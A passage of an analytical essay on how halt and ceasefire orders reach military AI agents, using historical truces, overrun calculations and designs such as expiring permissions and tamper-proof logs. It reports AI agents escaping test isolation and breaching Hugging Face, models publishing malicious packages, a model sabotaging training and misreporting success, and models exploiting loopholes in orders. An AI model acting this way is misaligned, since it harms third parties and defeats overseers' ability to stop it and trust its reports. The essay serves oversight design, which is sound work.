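| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Rest of the world | 120 | 17 June |

Under the schedule, the United States could lawfully keep two British warships that the USS Constitution captured near Madeira three days after ratification, although the British soon recaptured one. The schedule didn't prevent an attack on the Nautilus, a brig of the British East India Company, which met the American sloop Peacock in the Sunda Strait on 30 June. The British commander called across that the two countries were at peace. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and told him to haul down his flag. When he refused, Warrington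 opened fire, killed several of the crew and took the ship, then returned it once he had confirmed the news. The period allowed for news to reach those waters had ended six weeks earlier, but the drafters had made no provision for a captain who heard the news and didn't believe it.

### Six hours in November 1918

By 1918 armies had telegraphs, telephones and radio. Delegates signed the armistice at about 5 a.m. on 11 November and set the end of the fighting for 11 a.m., which left six hours to tell the troops. The historian Joseph Persico estimates that the two sides suffered 10,944 casualties on the Western Front that day, including 2,738 deaths. These figures include some casualties from before the signing.

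Many of the others fell after their commanders knew the war was about to end. American headquarters passed on the hour of the armistice but did not tell commanders what to do until then. Some kept their men under cover, while others went ahead with planned attacks. Henry Gunther, an American private, died at 10:59 while charging a German machine-gun position whose crew had tried to wave him back.

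The 1918 armistice took effect at 11:00, so nobody who attacked at 10:30 broke it. An AI agent told only that fighting ends at 11:00 would likewise be allowed to keep striking until 10:59. The Treaty of Ghent did better because it ordered ships to stop as soon as they heard of the peace, and gave extra time only to ships that hadn't heard. The equivalent order for an agent would be "stop when you receive this, and in any case by 11:00".

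### An order that Hiroo Onoda did not believe

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to fight on and never to take his own life. In October 1945 he and three companions found a leaflet saying the war had ended in August. They decided it was a trick, partly because someone had fired on them days before. Later that year aircraft dropped leaflets carrying a surrender order from General Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines. The order was genuine, but the four men studied it and decided it was also fake. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, with the same result.

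One of Onoda's companions surrendered in 1950, and the other two died in clashes in 1954 and 1972. The group killed around 30 islanders. In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop only if his superior officer ordered him to. The Japanese government traced his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi read him an order to cease all military activity, and Onoda obeyed, more than 28 years after the war ended.

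Onoda's case is an argument for letting agents check an order's signature. But Onoda rejected a real order from a general, then obeyed Taniguchi, a bookseller who no longer had any authority to give orders because the army in which he had commanded Onoda no longer existed. An agent with an old list of trusted officers could likewise ignore a new commander whom it can't verify and obey one who has since lost the authority to command it.

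### What the Hague Regulations require

Articles 36 to 41 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 set out the basic law of armistices. Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. Article 37 allows it to be general or local, and Article 39 lets the parties decide what contact to allow with civilians in the war zone and between civilians on the two sides.

Article 38 requires the parties to notify the responsible authorities and the troops of an armistice officially and "in good time". Fighting then stops either immediately after the notification or on a date that the parties have fixed. If they have fixed 06:00, a unit that attacks at 06:20 breaks the armistice even if it has heard nothing. If fighting stops on notification instead, that unit may not yet have been required to stop. The article doesn't say whether notifying a headquarters counts as notifying every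 soldier or machine under it.

The consequences of violating an armistice depend on who does it. A serious violation by one of the parties lets the other denounce the armistice under Article 40 and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. Under Article 41, a violation by private persons acting on their own initiative entitles the injured side only to demand their punishment or, if necessary, compensation, so an unauthorised shot by a civilian is not grounds for resuming the war.

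A military AI agent doesn't fit easily into the second category, because the armed forces that deploy it are part of the state and nobody can punish a program. Even if the agent defied a correctly delivered order, the other side would have good reason to treat the attack as the state's own act. Whether the attack was serious enough to justify resuming the war would still be debatable. An agent run by a private company acting without government orders would come closer to Article 41, and the company could be required to pay compensation. These are inferences, since the drafters had only people in mind.

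### Iranian fire after the truce of April 2026

The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on the evening of 7 April 2026, Washington time. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, ordered "all military branches" to cease fire. Parul (2026) reports in *US-Israel-Iran Ceasefire Latest Update* that state television broadcast his order nearly two hours after President Trump announced the deal. That delay came before any headquarters had begun to relay the order.

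Both sides expected the ceasefire order to reach field units late. Newsquawk's *US official says ceasefire will begin this evening* (2026) reported an American official's warning that orders might take time to reach the Revolutionary Guards' units. According to Haqqin.az's *Моджтаба Хаменеи объявил о прекращении огня*, Iranian media said the Guards' attacks would continue for a couple of hours because their forces operated almost autonomously from underground bases without telephone or internet connections.

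The next morning several Gulf states reported missile and drone attacks. Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed poor command and control in Iran and said that communications problems had left some commanders out of reach. Los Angeles Times' *Iran ceasefire deal frays as attacks continue; Trump’s peace terms remain unclear* (2026) reports that he suggested Iran send word to its distant units by "carrier pigeon". Hegseth thus publicly attributed the continued fire to late orders, although he was an official of the opposing side.

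The United States had helped cause the problem he was describing. At a Pentagon briefing that same morning, General Dan Caine said US forces had destroyed more than 2,000 Iranian command and control nodes (CNN transcript, 2026). The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) adds that Iran had decentralised its command after an earlier war so units could fight on if they lost contact with their leaders. Decentralising command makes a force harder to defeat, but also harder for its own government to stop.

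Iran gave a different explanation. According to AFP's *Iran attacked Kuwait, UAE after strikes on its oil facilities* (2026), state television said the attacks on Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates came a few hours after a 10 a.m. (06:30 GMT) strike on an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan island. A US defence official told Axios that neither the United States nor Israel had hit the refinery. *Middle East Overview April 2026* (2026), by the conflict monitor ACLED, nevertheless describes the Gulf attacks as a response to the bombing.

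The reported times don't fully support either account. Naharnet's *Iran attacks Kuwait, UAE after strikes on its oil facilities* reports that Kuwait had been under attack since 8 a.m. local time (05:00 GMT), an hour and a half before the Lavan strike, so that strike can't explain the first attacks. But Iran also cited other attacks on its territory, and Parul quotes an Israeli military official who said after the announcement that Israel was still striking Iran. Lag could also explain the first attacks. Parul's report, last updated at 02:14 GMT, already mentions Khamenei's order, so the order had been public for at least two and three-quarter hours when the attacks on Kuwait began. That is longer than the couple of hours Iranian media had predicted, but not implausible if the order had to reach a bunker with no telephone.

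Each government also had a reason to prefer its own explanation. By blaming broken communications, Hegseth could present the attacks as proof of American success and preserve the truce. Iran could appear in control of its forces by calling the attacks retaliation. Some units may have lost communications while others were retaliating, but none of these reports gives the time any particular unit received the order.

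At least one recall seems to have arrived in time. A B-52 bomber that had taken off the day before returned to a British air base with its weapons still under its wings, according to The War Zone.

### How many attacks a delay can cause

Overrun means the actions an agent takes after a halt order has taken effect and before the agent stops. If every agent stops as soon as it hears, a simple formula gives the total:

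overrun = number of agents × actions per agent per hour × lag in hours

Suppose a force runs 40 agents, each of which launches an attack every two hours on average, and a ceasefire order reaches them six hours late. The agents will launch 40 × 0.5 × 6, or 120, attacks during the delay without disobeying any order they have received.

Refusal would have to be common to do as much damage as a delay in the order's arrival. The highest average rate of non-compliance that Biyani and colleagues found across seven models was 3.6 per cent.

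| What happens to the 40 agents | Calculation | Attacks after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| All hear six hours late and stop | 40 × 0.5 × 6 | 120 |
| 36 hear after ten minutes, 4 after two days, and all stop | (36 × 0.5 × ⅙) + (4 × 0.5 × 48) | 99 |
| All hear at once, but 3.6% carry on for a day | 1.44 × 0.5 × 24 | About 17 |
| All hear at once, but 10 carry on for a day | 10 × 0.5 × 24 | 120 |

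A quarter of the agents would have to ignore the order for a whole day to cause the same overrun as a six-hour delay. In the second row, 90 per cent of the force stops within ten minutes, but the overrun is still 99 attacks, 96 of them by four unreachable agents. A commander who hears that most units have acknowledged the order therefore still knows little about how much fighting will follow.

The formula assumes a steady rate of attack, which real agents may not keep up. They may run out of targets or ammunition, and if a human has to approve each strike, an officer who knows about the truce can stop every strike. The formula can also underestimate the total, since an agent that knows a ceasefire is coming may attack faster.

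A later start time doesn't necessarily save lives either. If the two sides sign at 5 a.m. and fight until 11, the same 40 agents still carry out 120 attacks without breaking the agreement. The grace period protects the truce from accidental violations, but it reduces the number of attacks only if agents stop as soon as they hear about it.

### Agents that start other agents

An AI agent may split a large task among subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on one part. A subagent usually receives only the instructions the main agent wrote for it, not everything headquarters sends. If the main agent receives a ceasefire order and stops, the order may not reach its subagents.

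Suppose each of the 40 agents has started three subagents that attack at the same rate. If the order reaches the main agents immediately and the subagents six hours later, the overrun is 120 subagents × 0.5 attacks per hour × 6 hours, or 360 attacks. Headquarters would meanwhile have acknowledgements from all 40 main agents.

Shutting down the main agents can make this worse, because they may be the only programs that have a record of which subagents exist. It would be safer to have each agent pass on the order, wait for its subagents to confirm that they have stopped, and only then stop itself. If a subagent doesn't answer, headquarters needs another way to cut off its access to weapons. Perez makes the general point that stopping an AI system in one place may not stop its activity elsewhere.

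Software can also make an order easier to deliver. Soldiers have to hear it one unit at a time, but many agents depend on a model that runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier can cut them all off at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Cutting off access is fast, but it may also switch off agents that are defending a town or guiding an aircraft home, and it doesn't stop agents whose models run on board.

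### Orders that an agent forgets

A soldier who hears that the war is over will probably still remember it a week later, but an AI agent may lose a stand-down order when its context is compacted, as Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to wait for approval.

An agent might stop its attacks on the first day of a two-week truce and spend three days sorting surveillance reports. The software running it then condenses its history into a one-page summary that lists the unfinished targets but omits the truce. If the agent resumes its attacks, it is neither obeying nor defying the order, because it no longer has any record of it. The lag between issuing the order and the agent receiving it has in effect begun again, and will last until someone repeats the order.

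Commanders can reduce this risk by attaching the order to every step the agent takes, instead of sending it once as a message. They could also store it in the weapons-control software, which would then block a strike even if the agent had forgotten the order.

### Drones with no antenna

Some weapons can't receive an order at all. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Software on one of them chose its target, probably propane tanks. That drone flew wide and hit an apartment block instead, where its explosion killed three people who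 had taken shelter.

These drones used a narrow image recogniser on a small computer that sells for as little as $249. They were not language-model agents, and nobody had given them a goal in words. The account of how they worked comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and people who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it (Outlook India, 2026). If a truce had begun while the drones were in the air, no order to stop could have reached them. The same is true of any weapon without a communications link, whatever software it runs.

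This is a deliberate trade-off. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone that flies without a radio link has no control signal for the enemy to jam or trace back to the operator.

For one-way drones, the overrun is the number in the air when the ceasefire begins. If a unit launches 12 an hour and each can fly for 30 minutes, up to six will be in the air at any moment, and the unit can avoid an overrun only by stopping launches half an hour before the truce. For a munition that can circle for six hours, launches must stop six hours before. Ceasefire negotiators therefore need to know how long both sides' weapons can stay in the air and agree on the start time at least that far in advance. Mines remain dangerous far longer, and laws and designs that make a weapon's authority expire address this.

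### Agents nobody knew were acting

Whoever gives an order also has to know which agents to send it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

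OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July. For about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had carried it out. It could have shut down the whole test for some other reason, but it didn't know to order these agents to stop the attack. The delay came before anyone could issue the order, so a faster radio link or a signed message would not have shortened it.

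During a truce, the same ignorance could be dangerous on both sides. The victim would see an attack from an unknown source and probably suspect the enemy. The enemy government might sincerely deny it because it didn't know its own agent was responsible. A force that wants its ceasefire orders to reach every agent therefore needs an up-to-date register of the agents it runs, including subagents, and monitoring that can detect any agent acting outside its assigned network.

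### Telling a late order from a refusal

After an attack that breaks a truce, investigators would need to know when the order reached the agent, not just when someone sent it. A useful log would record five times: when the order took effect, when headquarters sent it, when it reached the agent's computer, when it entered the text the model was processing, and when the agent began its last attack. It is easy to confuse an order's arrival at the computer with its entry into the model's text. Yue's messages may have reached the machine while her agent was still busy with an earlier step. If so, a delivery receipt would have made the delay look like disobedience.

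The log should also record what the agent did with the order, including any signature check and a short statement of what the agent understood the order to forbid.

| What the log shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The order never entered the text the model was processing | Lag |
| The order arrived, but the agent judged it fake | Disbelief |
| The agent's restatement leaves out something the order forbade | Misunderstanding |
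| The agent restated the order correctly, then began a new attack | Refusal |
| The agent released the weapon before the order arrived and could not recall it | Lag, with no way to stop the weapon |
| The agent stopped, a later summary omitted the order, and attacks resumed | Lost instruction |

With many agents, the pattern of attacks also helps distinguish lag from refusal. If lag is the cause, each agent stops soon after it receives the order, even if some stop hours later than others. If agents are refusing, they keep attacking past that point. Investigators should therefore time each attack from when its agent received the order, because the two patterns can look identical when timed from the official start of the truce.

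The agent shouldn't be able to edit this record. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training run and reported success, so an agent's own account isn't enough. The weapons and the communication network should keep separate logs with synchronised clocks.

Even a good log may not persuade an enemy who can't see it, and a force will be reluctant to hand over records that reveal its targets and methods. It could instead give a mediator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every hour, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the logs. In a dispute, it could disclose only the relevant entries. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered them since, but not that they were accurate in the first place.

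To be useful in a ceasefire, the logs also have to show within hours whether the agent had received the order, before the other side decides how to respond. Investigators reconstructed much of what happened at Hugging Face because the agents had left more than 70,000 messages, but the findings were published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The truce with Iran was due to last two weeks.

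A drone without a link can't send its log back to its operators. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the terrain images and targeting code only because they recovered a computer from the wreckage and its contents were not encrypted. The most useful record for such a weapon is the launch time kept by the unit that fired it, because no one could have obeyed an order to stop after that.

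## What does an agent do when the order to stop is partial or unclear?

An order can arrive on time with a valid signature and still not make clear what the agent has to stop. The agent then has to interpret the order, and an unfinished objective gives it a reason to prefer an interpretation that lets it continue. In tests with everyday instructions, some models chose the interpretation that suited their goal even though they could say what the person had meant.

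Halt orders tend to leave seven things open. The ceasefires in the 1991 Gulf War and between Israel and Iran in June 2025 provide examples of all seven.

| Left open | Question for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | When exactly, and by whose clock? | "Approximately 6 hours from now" (2025) |
| Area | Where is the line, and does it matter where the weapon is or where the target is? | The two sides had no fixed ceasefire line for three days (1991) |
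| Types of activity | Which activities count as fighting? | Iraq could fly helicopters, and used some against rebels (1991) |
| Missions under way | When has a mission begun? | Both sides could complete "final missions" (2025) |
| Self-defence | Can the agent attack first if it expects an attack? | US units could fight if they faced "imminent attack" (1991) |
| The other side's conduct | Does the order lapse if the enemy breaks the truce? | Israel accused Iran of firing after the start, and Iran denied it (2025) |
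| Duration | When does the order end, and what follows? | The announcement had the war ending after 12 hours and also after 24 (2025) |

### The Israel-Iran ceasefire of June 2025

President Trump announced this ceasefire on social media just after 6 p.m. Washington time on 23 June, according to NTD's *Trump Announces Israel, Iran Have Agreed to Cease-Fire* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Trump announces ceasefire between Israel and Iran to conclude ’12 Day War’* quotes the post, in which Trump promised a "Complete and Total CEASEFIRE" in about six hours, once both countries had completed their "in progress, final missions". If the ceasefire held for 12 hours, the war would be over. But he then gave a second schedule in the same post, in which Iran would stop first, Israel would stop 12 hours later and the war would officially end after 24 hours.

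JNS's *Trump announces Israel-Iran ceasefire* puts the start at about midnight in Washington. OPB's *Trump is ‘not happy’ with Israel* (2025) gives it as around 04:00 GMT on 24 June, which is the same moment. The two schedules therefore looked like this:

| Time (GMT) | Opening of the post | Second schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00, 24 June | Complete ceasefire begins | Iran stops |
| 16:00, 24 June | War ends | Israel stops |
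| 04:00, 25 June | | War ends |

The post gave two schedules, which conflicted over whether Israel had to hold its fire for a 12-hour period. An Israeli planning agent with a list of missile launchers to destroy could have cited the second schedule and continued until 16:00. The post also allowed for final missions, but it didn't specify whether a mission was in progress once planners had approved it or only once the aircraft had taken off, or what should happen to a mission that was still unfinished after six hours.

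WRTV reports that Israel then accused Iran of launching missiles after the ceasefire had begun, and that Iran's military denied it. An Israeli AI agent and an Iranian one, each relying on its own side's account, would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the truce still bound them. Israel said it had agreed to the ceasefire, but Iran had not formally accepted it, according to OPB, so it was also unclear whether Iran had ever made a commitment.

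Trump said that both countries had broken the ceasefire. He warned Israel that dropping its bombs would be "A MAJOR VIOLATION" and wrote, "BRING YOUR PILOTS HOME, NOW!" Under his second schedule, an Israeli raid before 16:00 GMT would not have broken the ceasefire. An agent that followed the schedule literally could therefore have done what Trump was trying to prevent. The warning was much clearer than the ceasefire announcement because it named one party, one forbidden act and one required act.

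### The battle at Rumaila

The Gulf War ceasefire took effect at 08:00 on 28 February 1991. On 2 March, the US 24th Infantry Division attacked a retreating column of Iraq's Republican Guard near the Rumaila oil field. *The Victor* (Jamieson, 2015), an official Air Force history, puts the Iraqi losses at 346 armoured vehicles.

*Overwhelming Force*, Seymour Hersh's 2000 investigation in The New Yorker, describes the orders that applied. Commanders had to protect their troops and hold their positions. The division's commander, Major General Barry McCaffrey, needed his superior's approval for any offensive action, but he could fight if he faced "imminent attack". If an approaching vehicle had its turret turned away from its direction of travel, soldiers had to treat it as non-hostile. Otherwise they could treat it as hostile, but in both cases they first had to try to let the crew surrender.

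After the ceasefire, McCaffrey moved his forces east, within reach of the Iraqis' escape route. Shortly after dawn on 2 March, one of his units reported that retreating Iraqis had fired on it and that it had fired back. An Army inquiry later concluded that the Iraqis had fired two weapons. It reported no injuries or damage. Judging by the division's log, the main American attack began less than 40 minutes after this exchange. The division's operations officer, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Lamar, testified that the gap was about two hours. Nobody confirmed any more Iraqi fire in that time.

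McCaffrey has always said that he acted to protect his soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *One of the Biggest Gulf Battles Came After Cease-Fire* reports that he told the Senate the retreating units looked like a huge threatening force and that some had opened fire. "We elected to destroy the force," he said. The commander of his 1st Brigade was also certain the attack was justified, though he came to believe that the first Iraqi to shoot had panicked. But Lamar called the battle "a giant hoax". Other soldiers remembered tanks on flatbed trucks with their guns facing backwards, and an intelligence officer considered the attack a violation of the ceasefire.

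An Army investigator quoted later in *Overwhelming Force* said the case was closed "once we confirmed that rounds were indeed fired". That establishes that the Iraqis fired, but not that another attack was imminent when the Americans struck the column. According to an officer in the 1st Brigade, McCaffrey realised that the Iraqis could turn west and threaten his forces. If that possibility were enough to make an attack imminent, almost any armed enemy within range would meet the standard. The evidence fits a brief exchange of fire followed by an attack that went well beyond what self-defence required, although this is easier to judge from the records than it was that morning.

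An AI agent under the same rules would have had the same opportunity. It might also have had conflicting information, since one entry in the division's log records 200 trucks, many of them flatbeds, and the next records that report as wrong. An agent that controls where its drones fly could create the conditions for self-defence by moving them towards the enemy. McCaffrey's aide came to believe that McCaffrey had moved the division forward to provoke the Iraqis. Several senior officers at higher headquarters said they had not known about the move, and McCaffrey denied deliberately hiding it from headquarters.

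The next day, at the Safwan air base, the two sides agreed on a fixed ceasefire line to prevent another such battle, but they also created a new loophole. An Iraqi general asked for permission to fly helicopters, including armed ones, because officials needed to travel and the bombing had destroyed roads and bridges. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, agreed, as long as Iraq flew no fighters or bombers. Iraq then used helicopter gunships against the uprisings that followed. Jamieson notes that Schwarzkopf thought they made little difference compared with Iraq's tanks and artillery. Still, he had meant to permit transport but had permitted a type of aircraft instead. An order to an AI agent could go wrong in the same way if it listed the weapons the agent must not use instead of the effects it must not cause.

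### One message read by two agents

Suppose a headquarters sends this message to all its agents: "cease offensive operations in the northern sector from 1800; complete actions in progress". One agent assigns armed drones to targets, and another is working inside the computer network of an enemy supply headquarters. They could continue most of this work under a narrow reading of the message, but would have to stop much of it under a broad one.

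The drone agent's objective is to destroy 12 rocket launchers in the northern sector. At 18:00 it has destroyed three. A bomb is falling towards a fourth, and two drones are flying towards two more. An officer has approved strikes on another four, but the drones for those strikes are still on the ground. The last two launchers have no drone assigned. The number of further strikes depends on what the agent counts as an action in progress.

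| What counts as an action in progress | Strikes after 18:00 |
|---|---|
| A weapon already released | 1 |
| A drone already on its way to a target | 3 |
| A strike that an officer has approved | 7 |
| The mission to destroy all 12 launchers | 9 |

The headquarters probably meant one of the first two. But the wording could justify any of the four, and the last allows the agent to finish its whole mission. The message could even mean that agents must complete their actions by 18:00. An agent that read it that way might launch everything at 17:30, much as a few coding agents treated a request to stop as a deadline.

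The cyber agent has been copying the enemy's delivery schedules and is preparing to disrupt fuel supplies to the northern sector at 20:00. The servers are in the enemy capital, far to the south.

| Words in the message | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive operations" | Only the disruption, since copying schedules is intelligence work | Any activity in the enemy's network |
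| "In the northern sector" | The servers are outside the sector, so the order doesn't apply | The fuel is for the sector, so it does |
| "From 1800" | The agent can set up the disruption at 17:50 and let it run at 20:00 | Nothing the agent has set up can take effect after 18:00 |
| "Complete actions in progress" | The disruption has been in progress since the agent entered the network | The agent can finish only a command that is already running |

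A broad reading of the order is not always safer. If the drone agent stopped every flight, it might withdraw the drone watching for an ambush ahead of a friendly patrol. It would be more sensible for the agent to stop the strikes and keep the lookout, but this requires it to understand why the headquarters sent the message.

### A mistake or a convenient reading?

If the drone agent carried out seven more strikes, it might have sincerely believed that approved strikes counted as in progress. Or it might have understood what headquarters meant and chosen the reading that destroyed more launchers. Clearer training examples might fix a sincere mistake, but they would do less about an agent that looks for loopholes, because it could look for another one in the next order.

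Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested for this difference. In their first experiment, a model had to keep as many of its objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them, which in ordinary English means more than one. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66 per cent. It had understood the request, because it always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Neither the price of the objects nor the number available had much effect, and the model still tended to give away one when it had 10,000.

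Their second experiment used a rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings depending on how the words are grouped. In a card game, for example, one reading would give the model 10 points and the other 90. The researchers then swapped the two scores and asked again. A model that always used the same reading would average 50 points, while one that switched readings to suit its score would average 90. Of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited this ambiguity the most, though far from every time. In one response it first applied the usual reading, which gave it 10 points, then argued for the other because it had to get the maximum score.

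The researchers also included cards for which both readings gave the lower score. Claude accepted that score in 93 per cent of cases, so it usually followed the rule when neither reading allowed a higher score.

These were simple one-step questions to models from early 2025 or before, and not all of the models exploited the loopholes. The results are still relevant to halt orders because the models had an objective in their system prompt and a conflicting request from a user, like an agent that receives a ceasefire message during a mission. The system prompt told the models to keep or win as much as they could, so a model that used a loophole was following one of its instructions, but a mission order gives an agent the same kind of instruction.

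Choi and colleagues also used 36 short stories in which the person making a request was the agent's boss, equal or subordinate. They found no consistent effect of rank on how often models used a loophole. If that holds for military agents, they may exploit a vague order from a general as often as one from a corporal.

Investigators could adapt these tests after a suspicious strike. They would first ask fresh copies of the model, with no mission, what the message forbids. Then they would replay the event with an unambiguous order, such as "release no weapon after 1800, even from drones already in the air". If the agent still attacks, better wording alone won't fix the problem. Finally, they would keep the original message but reverse the agent's incentive, for example by giving it the goal of returning every drone undamaged.

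Suppose the agent treats approved strikes as "actions in progress" in 80 of 100 replays with its original mission. If it does so in about 78 replays with the reversed mission, it probably has a fixed misunderstanding of the phrase. If the figure drops to 15, its objective is influencing how it reads the order. Investigators can run this test on a model if they have kept the exact version and every input it had received. They could not test what McCaffrey would have done on the morning of 2 March 1991 if he had wanted to avoid a battle.

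An agent asked about its commander's intent can also give a surprising answer. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of ambiguous rule in a tax problem, and many models answered that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less, with some reasoning that lower taxes could help the economy. Similarly, a military agent might understand the wording of a ceasefire order but sincerely and wrongly conclude that its commander supports the ceasefire in public while still wanting the launchers destroyed.

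### Why stopping can take work

An agent that freezes at 18:00 may leave things worse than one that spends another hour winding down. Drones in the air need a route home. Troops withdrawing from a bridge are most exposed while they are moving, so someone has to cover them until they are clear. A cyber agent may have left tools running on other people's computers.

Anthropic disclosed an example of that last problem in July 2026, when it said its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. Ordering Mythos 5 to stop would not by itself have removed the package from any of them.

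Engineers call a stopped system's condition a safe state if the system does no further harm and people can leave it or recover it. The EU's AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". But Perez points out that the requirement is rarely detailed enough to determine what counts as a safe state. He surveyed forty AI governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again.

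Each agent in the example needs its own definition:

| | Drone-tasking agent | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| New activity | It assigns no more strikes | It enters no more systems and copies no more data |
| Activity already started | Drones fly home by a set route with their weapons locked | It cancels everything it has scheduled, including the disruption at 20:00 |
| What it leaves behind | Weapons that cannot return go to a disposal area chosen in advance | Its tools are inactive, and officers have a list of where they are |
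| What can continue | Lookout flights over friendly ground, if the order allows them | Nothing in the enemy's network |
| Who confirms it | Ground crews count the drones | A separate team checks that the tools are silent |

The cyber agent may also have to send commands to the enemy's network after the ceasefire has started in order to remove or disable its tools, and the enemy would have trouble telling these commands from another attack. If the agent leaves the tools in place, the enemy may find them later and conclude that the operation never stopped. The simplest solution is to remove or disable the tools before 18:00, if the order arrives early enough. Otherwise, officers should decide whether to send one final command to switch them off, perhaps after telling the other side through a mediator.

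An agent can also use "winding down" as an excuse to keep operating. It might fly a drone home over the launchers, or keep its network access indefinitely on the grounds that it hasn't finished cleaning up. The safe state therefore needs a time limit and a list of permitted steps, none of which should advance the original objective.

### Should an agent stop and ask?

The obvious rule for an unclear order is to stop and ask. This is usually right for a strike on a launcher that is not firing, because the launcher may still be there in 20 minutes and an unnecessary pause does far less damage than a broken truce. The rule is much harder to defend when the agent's drone is protecting a patrol under fire.

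A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the order forbids the action and *V* the harm if the agent goes ahead with a forbidden action. Pausing does harm *c* per minute, and an answer takes *t* minutes. The agent should stop and ask if

*q* × *V* > *c* × *t*

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the order forbids the action, and violating the order would cause 100 units of harm. The expected harm of going ahead is then 30 units.

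| Action | Harm per minute of waiting | Answer in 20 minutes | Answer in 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an idle launcher | 0.1 | Waiting costs 2: stop and ask | Waiting costs 0.2: stop and ask |
| Protect a patrol under fire | 5 | Waiting costs 100: continue and ask | Waiting costs 10: stop and ask |

The numbers are invented, and no commander could measure these harms this precisely, but the last row shows that the right choice depends partly on how quickly headquarters answers. A force that wants cautious agents therefore needs enough staff to answer their questions quickly. If 40 agents each send a question at 18:00 and one officer spends three minutes on each, the last agent waits two hours for an answer. Many of the questions will be the same, so the officer should send each ruling to every agent.

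Letting the agent estimate *q* for itself would be risky, since an agent that prefers convenient readings can convince itself that the order probably doesn't apply. It would be safer for commanders to decide in advance which activities pause when an order is unclear. The agent would always pause strikes and intrusions, and keep them paused if nobody answers its request for clarification. It would continue to protect people under attack while it waits for an answer.

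That exception needs tight limits, or it will allow another Rumaila. The agent could fire only at a weapon that is attacking people, and only while the attack continues, and it could not move its drones closer to the enemy. Under this rule, the American unit could have returned fire at dawn, but the division could not have gone on to destroy the column without approval. However, an enemy could shoot, pause and shoot again, and soldiers could die while the agent waited for the second shot. The choice is easier when the enemy attacks only the drones. They are uncrewed, so the agent can pull them back or let the enemy destroy them, because keeping a truce matters more than saving a drone.

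Better wording would prevent many of the questions. The headquarters could have sent this instead:

"From 1800 GMT, do not release any weapon or disrupt any enemy system, wherever it is. Cancel all strikes, including approved ones. Bring armed drones home by the southern route. Lookout flights may continue south of the river. Fire only to stop an attack on people while it is happening. Report suspected enemy violations, but they do not change this order. This order stays in force until this headquarters cancels it."

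This version deals with all seven gaps in the first table but still leaves some room for dispute. A drone might release a bomb at 17:59 that lands at 18:01, and the order doesn't cover the tools the cyber agent has already planted. If the truce itself is vague, the staff who turn it into orders have to choose a reading, or each agent will choose its own.

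## How can an agent's authority be made to end with the mission?

Even a clearly worded order works only if it reaches the agent and the agent obeys it. A force can rely less on delivery and obedience by deciding in advance what happens when no order comes. It can issue permissions that expire, set a default for lost contact, keep the controls out of the agent's reach and train the agent to accept being stopped. Each measure has drawbacks, and no treaty yet requires any of them specifically for AI agents.

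### Permissions that run out

Expiring authority is permission to act that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. In the earlier example, each of the fleet's 40 agents launched an attack every two hours on average. The ceasefire order reached them six hours late, so they launched 120 attacks after the truce began.

Now suppose each permission lasts two hours, and the headquarters that first learns of the truce renews the permissions at staggered times. When the truce takes effect, it stops renewing them. Some agents have nearly two hours left and others only a minute, so the average is one hour:

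average overrun = 40 × 0.5 × 1 = 20 attacks

maximum overrun = 40 × 0.5 × 2 = 40 attacks

Staggering the renewals keeps the number of attacks allowed after a truce begins close to 20, whenever that is. If headquarters renewed all 40 permissions at once, the average would be the same, but a truce that began just after a renewal would allow 40 attacks and one that began just before would allow none. If the command knows the hour of the truce in advance, it can reduce the number further by making every permission end then.

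Most of the benefit of expiring permissions comes from stopping agents that are hard to reach. In the earlier example, 36 agents heard of the truce after ten minutes and four after two days, and together they launched 99 attacks before hearing of it. Permissions that expire after two hours would cut that to about five, because the four isolated agents would stop an hour into the truce on average.

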